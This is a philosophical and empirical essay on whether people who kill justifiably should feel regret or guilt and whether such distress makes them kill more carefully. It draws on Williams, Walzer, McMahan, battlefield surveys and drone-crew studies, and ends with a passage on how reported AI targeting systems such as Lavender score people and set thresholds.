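### What the lorry driver is left with

Bernard Williams's lorry driver comes from "Moral Luck" (1976), which argues that luck affects how people must judge their own lives. A child may run out in front of only one of two equally careful drivers. Onlookers feel sorry for that driver and tell him it was not his fault. But in a passage that the legal scholar Voyiakis quotes, Williams says their sympathy presupposes "something special about his relation to the happening", which the driver's lack of fault cannot cancel.

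Williams added that people would have doubts about a driver who accepted their comfort too readily. They would wonder what was wrong with him if he agreed at once that he was blameless and asked when he could have his lorry back. According to Sussman, Williams thinks we would expect something like self-reproach even from a driver who was plainly not at fault.

People may expect a feeling even when it doesn't make sense, and self-reproach without fault looks like a mistake. Some philosophers reply that the driver is judging what he did by his values, not his obligations. He met every obligation he had, but he cares about children's lives and has ended one. If they are right, his regret is accurate, though guilt would not be.

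The driver wishes he had taken another road, but a soldier who is sure that he was right to shoot would shoot again, so killing on purpose does not necessarily give the soldier more reason for regret. Williams thought that regret always involves a wish that things had been otherwise, for instance that one had not had to act as one did, but not always a wish that one had acted differently. On this view, a soldier who would shoot again can still feel regret, because he can wish that the other man had surrendered.

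Williams had described a similar feeling in "Ethical Consistency" (1965), an essay on conflicts between obligations. Someone who finds that two of his beliefs cannot both be true gives one of them up, and nothing of it is left. But a man who wants both to stay at home and to go to sea can satisfy only one desire, and the other may trouble him for years. Williams thought conflicting obligations resemble conflicting desires in this respect. A person may be right to act on the weightier obligation, but the other one still applied to him, and it leaves what philosophers now call a *moral remainder*. He may feel this as regret, or find that he has something to make up for.

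Williams's example was Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Fives (2024) records two objections that modern commentators have made to the play. One is that Agamemnon cannot have both acted from necessity and been responsible. The other is that there are no real conflicts in which a man does wrong whatever he chooses and is left with regret. Williams thought both objections came from assumptions of modern moral philosophy that do not fit the play.

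The remainder argument requires an obligation that the killer overrode. Agamemnon certainly had one, since Iphigenia was innocent and his own child. It is much less clear that a soldier has any obligation to spare an enemy who is trying to kill him. But the play supports the duty claim in another way. The chorus dwells on how Agamemnon carried out the killing, describing him ordering his men to gag the girl and lift her over the altar like a goat. A father who did the same thing in horror would have seemed less monstrous.

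### Grief and composure

In *City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine accepted the common view that a wise man will wage just wars, but thought that a wise man who remembers he is human will lament having to. He argued that only the other side's wrongdoing makes a war just, and that this wrongdoing would be a cause for grief even if it led to no war. He concluded that everyone who thinks about these evils with pain should admit that they are misery. Anyone who thinks about them without pain is even worse off, since "he thinks himself happy because he has lost human feeling."

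Readers often cite this passage to support the duty claim, but it differs from that claim in three ways. Augustine asks the just warrior to grieve but does not ask him to think he has done wrong. He also asks for grief from everyone who contemplates war, including people who have never held a weapon, so the passage gives killers no special burden like the lorry driver's. And he calls the unfeeling man miserable, which is a judgement about his condition, not an accusation that he has broken a duty.

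Augustine emphasises happiness because all of *Book XIX* is a reply to philosophers who thought that people could make themselves happy in this life. The Stoics, prominent among them, held that nothing is truly bad for a person except his own vice, and so they regarded grief as resting on a false judgement. Seneca, a Roman Stoic of the first century, wrote in *On Anger* that a good man whose father is attacked will defend him without rage. He also imagined himself as a judge sending criminals to their deaths with the same face and state of mind as if he were killing a snake.

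Seneca accepted that even a brave soldier's knees may shake before a battle, but he did not count such involuntary reactions as emotions. His judge, who condemns a man as calmly as he would kill a snake, is a good test of the claim that people who kill justifiably ought to feel distress. The judge is fair, hates nobody and sentences only the guilty. If he lacks anything besides distress, it is probably the recognition that a man's death is different from a snake's. A judge who saw the difference and stayed calm would be harder to criticise, unless one already agrees with Augustine that grief is the right response to human misery.

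Soldiers have a practical reason for composure that does not depend on Stoic philosophy. A soldier who has just shot someone may have wounded comrades to carry and another attacker to watch for, and he can grieve later. This is a good reason not to demand distress during the fighting. It is a weaker reason not to demand it afterward, and neither Augustine nor Williams said that the feeling must come at once. It does not excuse the policeman who whistles on his way to lunch, since he has no urgent task that requires composure.

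### Penance after Hastings

In 1066, Duke William of Normandy invaded England under a banner from the pope, which signalled that the Church thought his cause just. The Norman bishops still imposed penances on his victorious army, and a papal legate, Bishop Ermenfrid of Sion, confirmed them. Historians usually date the penances to 1070, but Cowdrey (1969), in *Bishop Ermenfrid of Sion and the Penitential Ordinance*, argues that the bishops may have drawn them up in 1067, when the events were fresh.

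A man owed a year's penance for each person he knew he had killed in the battle, and forty days for each person he had wounded without knowing whether they died. If he had lost count, he could do penance one day a week for the rest of his life, or give alms instead. Archers, who could not know how many people their arrows had hit, owed three Lents. A man who had wanted to strike someone but had not managed to owed three days. Anyone who had fought only for gain owed the full penance for ordinary homicide, which, according to Cowdrey, was usually seven years.

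The bishops clearly thought that killing in William's war was much less serious than murder but still called for penance, though their reasons are less clear. They may have believed that all killing stains the killer, however just the cause. Or they may have suspected the soldiers' motives. Cowdrey notes that knights came to William from many parts of France, some drawn by the justice of his cause and some by his generosity. If the bishops were worried about motives, penance was a precaution against greed or cruelty that a soldier might not notice in himself, and a man who had fought from pure motives would have had little to repent. Not all churchmen of the period thought that soldiers had anything to atone for. Cowdrey cites a saying, then wrongly attributed to Augustine, that soldiering is no offence but soldiering for plunder is a sin. The abbot Abbo of Fleury had quoted it with approval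 several decades before the battle.

Penance also consists mostly of actions. Confessors hoped for sorrow, but a man could fast and give alms without feeling much about the Englishmen he had killed, and an archer who didn't know whether he had killed anyone still had to do penance for three Lents. The rules are therefore better evidence for a duty to make amends after killing than for a duty to feel distress. Amends have some advantages over distress, because a person can make them at will, other people can see whether he has, and the amends come to an end.

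### Doing right and being guilty

None of this is an argument that a justified killer should feel guilty. For that, defenders of the duty claim usually turn to Walzer's *Political Action* (1973), an essay on what he calls the problem of dirty hands. His main example is a politician who comes to power promising to end a colonial war. Terrorists have hidden bombs in apartment buildings in the colonial capital, set to go off within twenty-four hours. The security forces have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings.

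Walzer thinks that the politician did what he should have done and also committed a moral crime. The politician should therefore believe that he is guilty, because he is, and not merely feel bad. His willingness to acknowledge his guilt is, in Walzer's words, "the only evidence he can offer us" that he is both good enough for politics and not too good for it. His scruples keep him from pretending that his hands are clean, but they did not make him let the bombs go off.

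Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, deny that a person can be guilty of doing the right thing. On one version of their view, which Walzer discusses, moral rules summarise what has usually worked, and someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may even be proud of it. Another version, which he takes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, treats guilt as useful because people who feel guilty about breaking rules will not break them lightly. Walzer objects that this explanation undermines the guilt it is meant to support, since someone who is convinced that he did nothing wrong will find it hard to feel guilty merely because guilt is good for him. It would also mean that innocent people should suffer for the general benefit. Hare's argument is a form of the restraint claim, and its merits depend on whether guilt makes people behave better.

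Later writers have defended Walzer's demand for suffering. Tillyris, in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, quotes Stephen de Wijze, who takes guilt in such cases as a sign that morality itself makes conflicting demands, which no calculation can settle "without remainder". He denies that the guilt is a leftover from a more primitive morality. This is Williams's idea applied to politics. It explains why the politician's guilt might be accurate, but only if he has wronged someone.

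Walzer is careful about that condition. He compares the politician with Augustine's soldier, who is sad about killing in a just war but does not believe it is wrong, and he accepts that nothing more than sadness can be asked of such a soldier. Another of his examples counts against a duty to feel guilty. Some armies give a few members of a firing squad rifles loaded with blanks, so that no one knows whether he fired a fatal shot. Even if the execution is just and the men know it, they may feel guilty because the inhibition against killing is so strong. Walzer thinks using the blanks is then entirely justified and says we should be glad whenever it works, since it spares an innocent shooter some suffering. The case would be different if a member of the squad believed the prisoner was innocent but fired for some overriding political reason. If the blanks comforted him, he could not have held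 that belief seriously.

So whether guilt is fitting depends on whether the killer has wronged the person who died. Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) contains an influential account of when he has not. McMahan argues that a person who is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm to others loses his right not to be attacked, and calls such a person *liable*. Killing a liable person does not wrong him if it is necessary to stop the threat and proportionate to it. The gunman killed by the policeman is clearly liable. The policeman has overridden no claim of the gunman's, so there is no moral remainder, and if he felt guilty he would be mistaken about what he had done.

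McMahan's argument does not rule out regret, however, and one of his own examples suggests why. A careful driver keeps his car in good repair, but a freak accident sends it out of control towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up. McMahan holds that the driver is liable, because he chose to drive and knew that cars sometimes go out of control. Although the pedestrian may kill him without wronging him, he has done nothing blameworthy, and she would have good reason to be sorry that one of them had to die. Many enemy soldiers are in a similar position. A nineteen-year-old conscript who believes what his government tells him may be liable to attack, but his death is still terrible luck.

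McMahan's account also protects fewer killers from guilt than it may seem to. In his view, fighting for a just cause does not make soldiers liable to be killed, so soldiers on the unjust side usually wrong the people they kill. Bystanders are not liable either. Suppose the officer's strike also killed the enemy commander's two daughters, and was justified because it prevented a much larger massacre. The girls had done nothing to lose their right to live, and the officer overrode it. Here the remainder argument applies in full, and Walzer's may too. We could reasonably expect her to think she owes the family something, and doubt her character if she regarded the daughters' deaths, like their father's, as simply part of a successful strike.

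She may not know for years whether the massacre would have happened. Walzer considers the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's suggestion that this uncertainty is the true source of anguish in such cases, which would mean she could stop feeling guilty once events had proved her right. Walzer rejects this view, comparing someone who waits for the verdict of history to an anxious gambler and pointing out that a good outcome would not change what she did to the girls.

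### The weather pilot

On the morning of 6 August 1945, Major Claude Eatherly flew over Hiroshima to check the weather, about an hour ahead of the plane that carried the atomic bomb. He reported that conditions were good enough for the attack. After the war he spent long periods in psychiatric hospitals and committed a series of petty crimes. In June 1959 the German philosopher Günther Anders wrote to him, and they began corresponding about the bombing. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) describes Eatherly as feeling immense guilt over a "relatively minor role". A journalist who investigated his life in the 1960s doubted that the guilt was as deep as Eatherly's admirers believed.

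If Eatherly's guilt was genuine, it went well beyond his responsibility. He did not build the bomb, choose the city or give the order. Anders still took the guilt seriously because he feared that modern technology allows people to be used "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they cannot imagine. He thought Eatherly's failure to get over Hiroshima showed that Eatherly was at least trying to grasp what he had taken part in, and that his conscience had survived.

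Hiroshima is not a clear test of the duty claim, because many people think the bombing was unjustified and nearly all the victims were civilians. But the case helps to separate guilt from agent-regret. Some philosophers say that agent-regret makes sense only if a person's act was decisive in causing the harm. Eatherly's report was decisive in one respect. If there had been heavy cloud over Hiroshima, the bomb would probably have fallen on another city. These people died, rather than others, partly because of what he reported. That gives him good reason for lasting and painful regret, but it does not make him guilty of the whole attack.

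Paul Tibbets, who commanded the mission and flew the plane that dropped the bomb, told interviewers for decades that he slept well. If distress were a measure of responsibility, Eatherly would have been more responsible for Hiroshima than Tibbets was, which is absurd. Anyone who holds the duty claim should also want the distress to be in some proportion to what the person did. Otherwise they have no grounds to object when guilt over a weather report ruins a man's life.

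Walzer noticed the same difficulty in the kind of politician the sociologist Max Weber admired, who does terrible things for good reasons and suffers for them for the rest of his life. Nobody else can check how much such a man suffers, since "he himself fixes the price he pays", and Walzer suspects some of these men of hypocrisy and others of masochism. He thinks society sometimes needs to express their suffering publicly and sometimes needs to limit it. He therefore prefers a definite penance, something like the one the bishops of Normandy offered their soldiers, after which a person's hands are as clean as they can be. *Dirty Virtue*, an essay on Walzer's view of character, adds that the guilt he asks for may damage a politician's character and practical reasoning more than he allows. This matters for someone who must keep making decisions about other people's lives, because he needs to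 be able to think about more than his own guilt.

### Who should carry the burden

Soldiers mostly kill on behalf of other people. If the duty claim is true, a state that orders justified killings is also asking its soldiers to do things they ought to feel distress about afterward. The philosophers Michael Robillard and Bradley Strawser have argued that states can morally exploit soldiers in this way. Ordinary exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, for instance by paying a desperate worker very little. *Moral exploitation*, in their sense, means unfairly shifting moral burdens onto someone poorly placed to refuse them, such as having to make grave moral decisions and live with responsibility for the results.

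Robillard and Strawser have in mind recruits who enlist very young, know little about the wars in which they may have to fight, and cannot choose among those wars once they have signed. The citizens who benefit may hardly think about the killing. Soldiers can be exploited even if they volunteer and draw a salary, since people often agree to exploitative bargains. A stronger objection is that someone has to do this work if a country is to defend itself, and that surgeons and firefighters also carry burdens for others. Whether soldiers are exploited then depends on how fairly the state treats them, including whether it tells recruits the truth about what they may have to do, allows them to refuse a war they think unjust, and looks after them when they come home.

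The arrangements after Hastings were not very fair by this standard. The bishops set penances for knights, archers and even men who had only wished to strike a blow, but did not mention the duke who had led them. The nineteenth-century historian E. A. Freeman thought this cast doubt on the document, because William would have owed two thousand years of penance for the two thousand Englishmen he was said to have killed. Cowdrey replies that people commonly gave alms in place of penance, and that William may have done so by founding Battle Abbey.

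A state that takes the problem seriously cannot solve it just by making its soldiers feel less. Training could deaden their distress, and some writers hope that autonomous weapons will spare them the burden altogether. But if a decent person would feel regret after killing, training that removes the regret protects soldiers from suffering by making them worse people. Citizens would do better to take on part of the burden. They could learn what was done for them, compensate the families of bystanders, and listen to the people who did the killing. If people thank a veteran for his service but he can see that they would rather not hear what it involved, he might feel much as Patricia did about her friends' reassurances.

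The claim that people have a duty to feel distress after a justified killing is most plausible as a claim about regret. A decent person who has killed an enemy will usually be sorry at some point that it came to that, though he need not think he did wrong. If he has killed people who were not liable to be killed, he has reason to feel something closer to guilt and to make what amends he can. Someone who never feels any of this may have a serious defect of character, but this takes time to judge, since he may at first feel nothing because he is in shock, or weep mainly out of self-pity.

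Such a defect is no reason to think the person less responsible. Criticising the officer for not regretting the man's death assumes that the death was her doing, so her coldness cannot also be a reason to blame her less for it.

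## Does distress make people kill more carefully?

Nobody appears to have published a study that tests the restraint claim by measuring how soldiers feel about killing and then recording how well they choose targets. The existing evidence comes from history, experiments on frightened and exhausted soldiers, surveys, and soldiers' own stories. Much of it is about fear or anger, which may affect aim and judgement quite differently from distress at killing.

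### The girl with the goats

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now writes about military technology, tells a story in *Army of None* (2018) that supports the restraint claim about as well as a single case can. In 2004 his sniper team was hiding on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of about five or six came by with some goats. She walked a long loop around the team, watching them, and they later realised that a noise they had heard was her radio. She was scouting for the Taliban. Fighters arrived soon after she left, and a gunfight followed.

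Afterwards the men discussed what to do if something similar happened again. Nobody suggested shooting the child. Scharre points out that the laws of war set no minimum age for combatants, and he thinks scouting for the enemy made her a lawful target. In his view, a robot programmed only to follow the law would have shot her. The men held back, at some risk to themselves, because killing her would obviously have been wrong.

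If Scharre has the law right, legal rules cannot explain this restraint. Distress may not explain it either. In his account, the idea of shooting the girl never came up, so the men were not wanting to shoot and feeling too sick to do it. They already gave her life so much weight that they did not consider shooting her, and that is concern in the sense used here, whatever they felt at the time.

A more famous argument for a natural restraint on killing comes from the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall. After the Second World War he claimed that only 15 to 20 per cent of American riflemen had been able or willing to fire at the enemy. Later historians found little evidence that he had ever counted. Even if his figure were right, some men may have held their fire because they feared being shot, not because they were reluctant to kill. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous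 Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller cites a figure of about 90 per cent for American soldiers who fired in combat by the Vietnam War, which he attributes to training and the instinct for self-preservation. If there is an inborn resistance to killing, armies can evidently overcome most of it. Nor does a soldier who fires less often necessarily choose his targets better.

### Killing as routine

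People who want soldiers to feel something when they kill often fear what soldiers will do if they feel nothing. Renic and Schwarz accept that rage and hatred have caused many atrocities, but think this account omits those committed without passion. In the Boer War, British forces under Lord Kitchener hunted guerrillas in drives organised like a sporting shoot, and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. They also cleared the countryside of women and children. In Vietnam, the US defense secretary Robert McNamara, a former car executive, tried to run the war by numbers, above all the count of enemy dead. American soldiers came to see anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a possible enemy. An army medic later said that the body count had rewarded death and ruined his comrades' values.

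Renic and Schwarz use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people come to take part in such killing. In 1973 Kelman identified three processes that weaken people's usual inhibitions against violence. *Authorisation* happens when someone with legitimate authority orders, encourages or quietly tolerates the violence, so the person who carries it out leaves the question of right and wrong to his superiors. *Routinisation* turns killing into a series of small tasks, so people have fewer decisions to make and lose sight of what they are doing as they attend to the details. *Dehumanisation* strips the victims of their standing as people, so ordinary moral rules no longer seem to apply to them. Kelman thought the killers were dehumanised too, because they stopped making their own judgements.

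All three could affect the officer with the list. Her superiors have approved the system and its rules. Each entry looks much like the last and describes a man by his phone and his movements. She could be kind and still work a whole shift without having to ask herself whether somebody ought to die.

The American drone programme is a more recent example. Officials at first justified it as a way to kill confirmed, top-ranking terrorists, but Renic and Schwarz argue that the standard slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms. An intelligence source told a journalist that analysts stopped using a hunted man's name and thought of him as a "selector", meaning an identifier such as a phone number. Renic and Schwarz add in a note that this dehumanisation occurred mainly among policymakers. Many accounts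 from drone crews describe psychological strain and an odd intimacy with the people on their screens. If that is right, the people most distressed by the killing had little say in who was targeted, so their distress could not have done much to restrain it.

These examples support the view that people kill more readily when nothing makes them think about the victim, but they are weaker evidence that distress makes people kill more carefully. Himmler's men were often distressed by what they saw but went on killing. American soldiers in Vietnam were hardly dispassionate, and they were rewarded for body counts regardless of what they felt. Renic and Schwarz also chose campaigns that had gone terribly wrong and don't compare them with orderly campaigns in which few civilians died. They accept that armies have always needed systems, and that the laws of war restrain soldiers by fixing some rules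 in advance. Their history shows that people can commit atrocities calmly, but not whether angrier or more frightened people would have killed fewer civilians in the same campaigns.

### What fear and anger do

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that soldiers' feelings mostly make their conduct worse. He argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, though not perfectly. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target. It also feels no anger or frustration. Arkin cites Walzer's remark that fear and hysteria are always latent in combat and push soldiers towards crimes.

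He also argues that stress can cause honest mistakes, because people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which he calls "scenario fulfilment". In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. They believed a fighter was diving to attack them, although the ship's instruments showed the aircraft was climbing.

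Heller has collected experiments that support Arkin on this point. In one pair of studies, researchers put experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs through simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather, hard exercise and abuse from superiors. The men's attention, memory and reasoning suffered more than they would have from alcohol intoxication or sedatives. In another study, anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 per cent. Infantrymen on a realistic shooting course fired at more targets, both friends and enemies, when under high stress, and the researchers attributed this to self-preservation. When police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering, anxiety almost doubled their error rate, to nearly 20 per cent.

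But the experimenters made people afraid for themselves, and often exhausted them too. Nobody in these studies was upset about having killed someone, or worried about killing the wrong person. Fear of being shot gives a police officer a reason to fire early, whereas dread of shooting an innocent man gives him a reason to wait. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against relying on frightened people, but almost no evidence about people who are distressed by killing. *Battlefield ethics training*, an article on military exercises, describes the effect of stress on the moral side of such decisions as less well understood, though it cites evidence that people who are short of sleep are worse at noticing that a choice is a moral one.

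Heller reports that angry people pay less attention to their surroundings, ignore new information and take more risks. They may also blame people who had nothing to do with what angered them. A soldier whose friend was killed by a roadside bomb in the morning may be angry at a family he meets at a checkpoint that afternoon. Heller also reports that asking soldiers to suppress an emotion while they make a decision does not work. It weakens their memory and can even strengthen the emotion.

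### The survey in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about how soldiers behave is a survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team. Between August and October 2006, the team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. It asked about ethics for the first time, at the request of commanders there who wanted to improve training (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). The Army repeated the survey the next year. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives the soldiers' answers for both years.

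| What soldiers reported | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

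In 2006 only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, according to Human Rights First, an American advocacy group. In each service, 17 per cent said that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents.

The survey also linked misconduct to anger. In the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, the acting Army surgeon general said that soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or had symptoms of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as soldiers with little anger. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official was more reassuring, saying that anger was normal in troops who had seen friends killed and that those with harsh thoughts about civilians had not acted on them.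 Her second claim is hard to reconcile with the many soldiers who admitted unnecessary damage or blows.

The figures have serious limits. Soldiers reported their own conduct, and some may have hidden their worst acts. HuffPost noted that the team chose the units that had seen the most combat, so the answers may make the Army as a whole look worse than it was. The published numbers also differ slightly. HuffPost reported that just over half of soldiers would turn in a comrade for killing or wounding an innocent civilian, while the later table gives 44 per cent. Most importantly, heavy combat might cause both the anger and the misconduct, in which case calming soldiers down would reduce misconduct by less than the correlation suggests.

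Warner and colleagues surveyed soldiers from one Army brigade in Iraq in 2008. Among the 421 who responded, those with probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of having damaged property, or hit or kicked someone, when it wasn't necessary. After the researchers adjusted for combat exposure and other differences between the soldiers, the association with PTSD disappeared. The association with depression remained but fell just short of statistical significance. Only 28 soldiers admitted this kind of mistreatment, so a few different answers could have changed the result. *Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) did find a modest link between aggression and misconduct.

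PTSD and depression are the closest thing in these surveys to the distress that the restraint claim is about, and the soldiers who had them did not report treating civilians better. But the questionnaires do not show whether a soldier was distressed about people he had killed. A soldier with nightmares about a family he shot at a checkpoint could get the same score as one with nightmares about a friend who died beside him.

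The study's most encouraging result concerned training more than mental health. The brigade's leaders held discussions of 60 to 90 minutes with their own soldiers about how to treat non-combatants, using film clips that included the village scenes in *Platoon*. The share of soldiers who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 per cent before the training to 5 per cent afterwards, and the share who would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. Fewer soldiers also reported hitting or kicking people, though that drop could have been due to chance. The researchers had no untrained control group and did not follow the same individuals, so they cannot be sure that the training caused the changes. They thought the training probably worked less because of the films than because leaders made clear what they expected, which would mean that leaders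 can restrain angry soldiers without first reducing their anger.

Fighters who enjoy violence better illustrate what missing inhibitions can do. Psychologists who work with armed groups use the term *appetitive aggression* for finding violence against others fascinating and thrilling. *Aggression inoculates against PTSD symptom severity*, a study of fighters in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, linked it to milder trauma symptoms. Former fighters in such groups say that violence frightened them at first but came to seem normal with repetition. *Combat high or traumatic stress* found that violent offending was associated with appetitive aggression and not with trauma symptoms. So low distress can be a bad sign if it comes from enjoying killing. The officer, however, takes no pleasure in her strikes, and these studies are no reason to think her calm makes her more violent.

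### Mercy and mistakes

Compassion seems more likely than anger to restrain a killer, but Heller thinks it matters much less in war than critics of autonomous weapons suppose. A soldier may lawfully kill an enemy combatant who has not surrendered and is not wounded or captured, so the law does not require mercy towards him. Much modern killing also happens at a distance. A bombardier at 25,000 feet cannot see anyone's face, and Heller thinks drone operators, who see their targets as "little more than moving smudges", are not much better placed. This conflicts with the accounts of intimacy and strain that Renic and Schwarz mention. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a crew that watches a house for days is likely to see more of the people in it than a crew called in for a single strike.

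Heller's strongest point is that compassion for civilians does not stop a soldier from shooting a civilian he is sure is an insurgent. By one estimate he cites, misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and by another it caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Soldiers who could feel compassion also often kill civilians on purpose. Heller cites a list of 20 places where more than 1,000 civilians were being killed deliberately each year.

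Heller also questions whether mercy towards combatants is always good. At Anzio, in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had not noticed that he was exposed. They frightened him off instead of shooting him. Walzer tells the story as an example of humanity in war, but their sergeant was annoyed because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German might have gone on to murder prisoners or Jews, and that an army which spared its enemies often enough would lose. Heller's first worry is speculative, since the man might equally have deserted. The second is reasonable, but it is not an objection to occasional mercy. Sympathy did restrain the British soldiers, and these worries bear only on whether it should have.

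Heller's figures on misidentification also weaken the case for mercy more than the case for concern. Mercy, as he describes it, is a change of heart just before the shot. Concern can begin much earlier, when an officer asks for another look at the courtyard or asks how old the phone match is. Such questions might catch a misidentification. The estimates do not separate mistakes caused by carelessness from those that no amount of checking would have prevented.

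More concern would probably not have prevented the mistake that Ray Ramos describes in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In August 2009, Ramos was leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. The platoon was twenty hours into a firefight and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos remembers the panicked radio call and his stomach dropping, and he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

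He almost certainly cared about the men he hit, since they were on his own side. But his distress came only after the shooting, too late to help them. Before he fired, every report supported the same conclusion, so he had little reason to doubt them. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he firmly opposes letting a machine make the decision. He argues for keeping a person in charge because the decision requires judgement, such as telling whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb. Concern may make someone look harder at that child, but they still need time and reliable information to judge correctly.

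### Crews who watch their targets

Drone crews seem ideal for testing the restraint claim. They kill at no physical risk to themselves, which removes much of the fear, and they often watch both the target and the aftermath. Psychologists have studied them repeatedly, but mainly to find out whether the work makes them ill.

In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had higher rates of mental health diagnoses and counselling, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, deployments and earlier mental health problems. In 2014, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that 4.3 per cent of the 1,084 Air Force drone operators they surveyed had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. That was below the 10 to 18 per cent they cite for troops returning from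 deployment, but well above the rate of less than one per cent in drone operators' medical records. Some operators may hide their symptoms from military doctors because a diagnosis can get them removed from flying duties.

Crews with a low rate of PTSD may still feel strongly about killing, because PTSD is a disorder with particular symptoms, and an operator could be deeply sorry about a man's death without having any of them. The studies also do not record whether distressed operators asked more questions before a strike, called off more attacks or killed fewer bystanders. Even if the rate had been 50 per cent, we would not know whether the operators made ill by the job had also become more careful.

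Research on ground troops has looked more closely at killing itself. *The impact of reported direct and indirect killing on mental health symptoms* (2010) used screening results from 2,797 American soldiers back from Iraq, 40 per cent of whom said they had killed or been responsible for killing. Those who said this had more PTSD symptoms, abused alcohol more, were angrier and had more trouble in their relationships, even after the researchers allowed for combat exposure. But the researchers measured exposure with only three questions, about being wounded, seeing bodies and seeing someone killed, so some of the difference may still be due to the fighting in general.

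How killing affects a soldier also seems to depend on who was killed. *Combat exposure and behavioral health in U.S. Army Special Forces* reports that earlier studies consistently linked killing a non-combatant to worse health, while their findings on killing an enemy were mixed. One found that killing an enemy seemed to protect against PTSD. This pattern broadly fits the view that soldiers have more to regret when they kill people who were not liable to be killed. *Development of a Group Psychotherapy for Combat Veterans With Moral Injury*, a treatment protocol from 2026, estimates that 10 to 30 per cent of American combat infantry in Iraq and Afghanistan reported killing non-combatants.

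If killing leaves some soldiers angrier, it could even make them less careful the next time. The 2010 study linked killing to anger, and the Army's survey linked anger to mistreating civilians. No one has shown that both links hold for the same soldiers, but an army that values distress as a safeguard should take the possibility seriously. Klimecki and Singer also found that people overwhelmed by someone else's suffering tend to withdraw, so a distressed operator might look away from the screen rather than check the next house more carefully.

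The evidence so far gives an army good reason to keep people who are frightened, exhausted or furious away from decisions to kill, and to be wary of anyone who enjoys killing. Concern can restrain people, as it did on Scharre's mountain, but it does not guarantee that they will identify a target correctly. Distress at killing has not been tested as a safeguard. Researchers could start by asking operators how they feel about strikes they have already approved, then giving them a simulated target list with a few planted errors, such as an old phone record or a child's bicycle in the yard, to see who finds them.

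## How are machine-generated targets produced and approved?

The example gives the officer twenty seconds for each strike, a figure from an account of the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a program that the Israeli military reportedly used to find members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two Palestinian armed groups. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served since the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and said they had worked with AI that generated targets. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reprints the article.

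The Israeli military rejects much of what the officers said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems. Meyer (2024) notes in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report on Lavender does not independently confirm them.

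### Scores and thresholds

Engineers give a program like Lavender data about people whom the military already believes to be militants. The program finds features that these people have in common, then looks for the same features in everyone else. According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

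Three people familiar with the systems gave the Washington Post a similar description, according to The Jerusalem Post. They said a person's score could rise if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address or phone number, or was named in Hamas files. Some of these features have innocent explanations, especially in a war, when families change address each time they flee.

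One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the program more likely to pick out civilians by mistake, because it had learned to treat these workers' patterns of communication as suspicious.

A score of this kind ranks people. It is a true probability only if about 80 of every 100 people rated 80 turn out to be militants, which someone has to check against the facts. To turn the ranking into a list of targets, someone has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which a person counts as a potential target. In a 2023 lecture, an officer introduced as "Col. Yoav", who ran the data science and AI centre of the intelligence unit 8200, said that his team ranked the results and determined the threshold.

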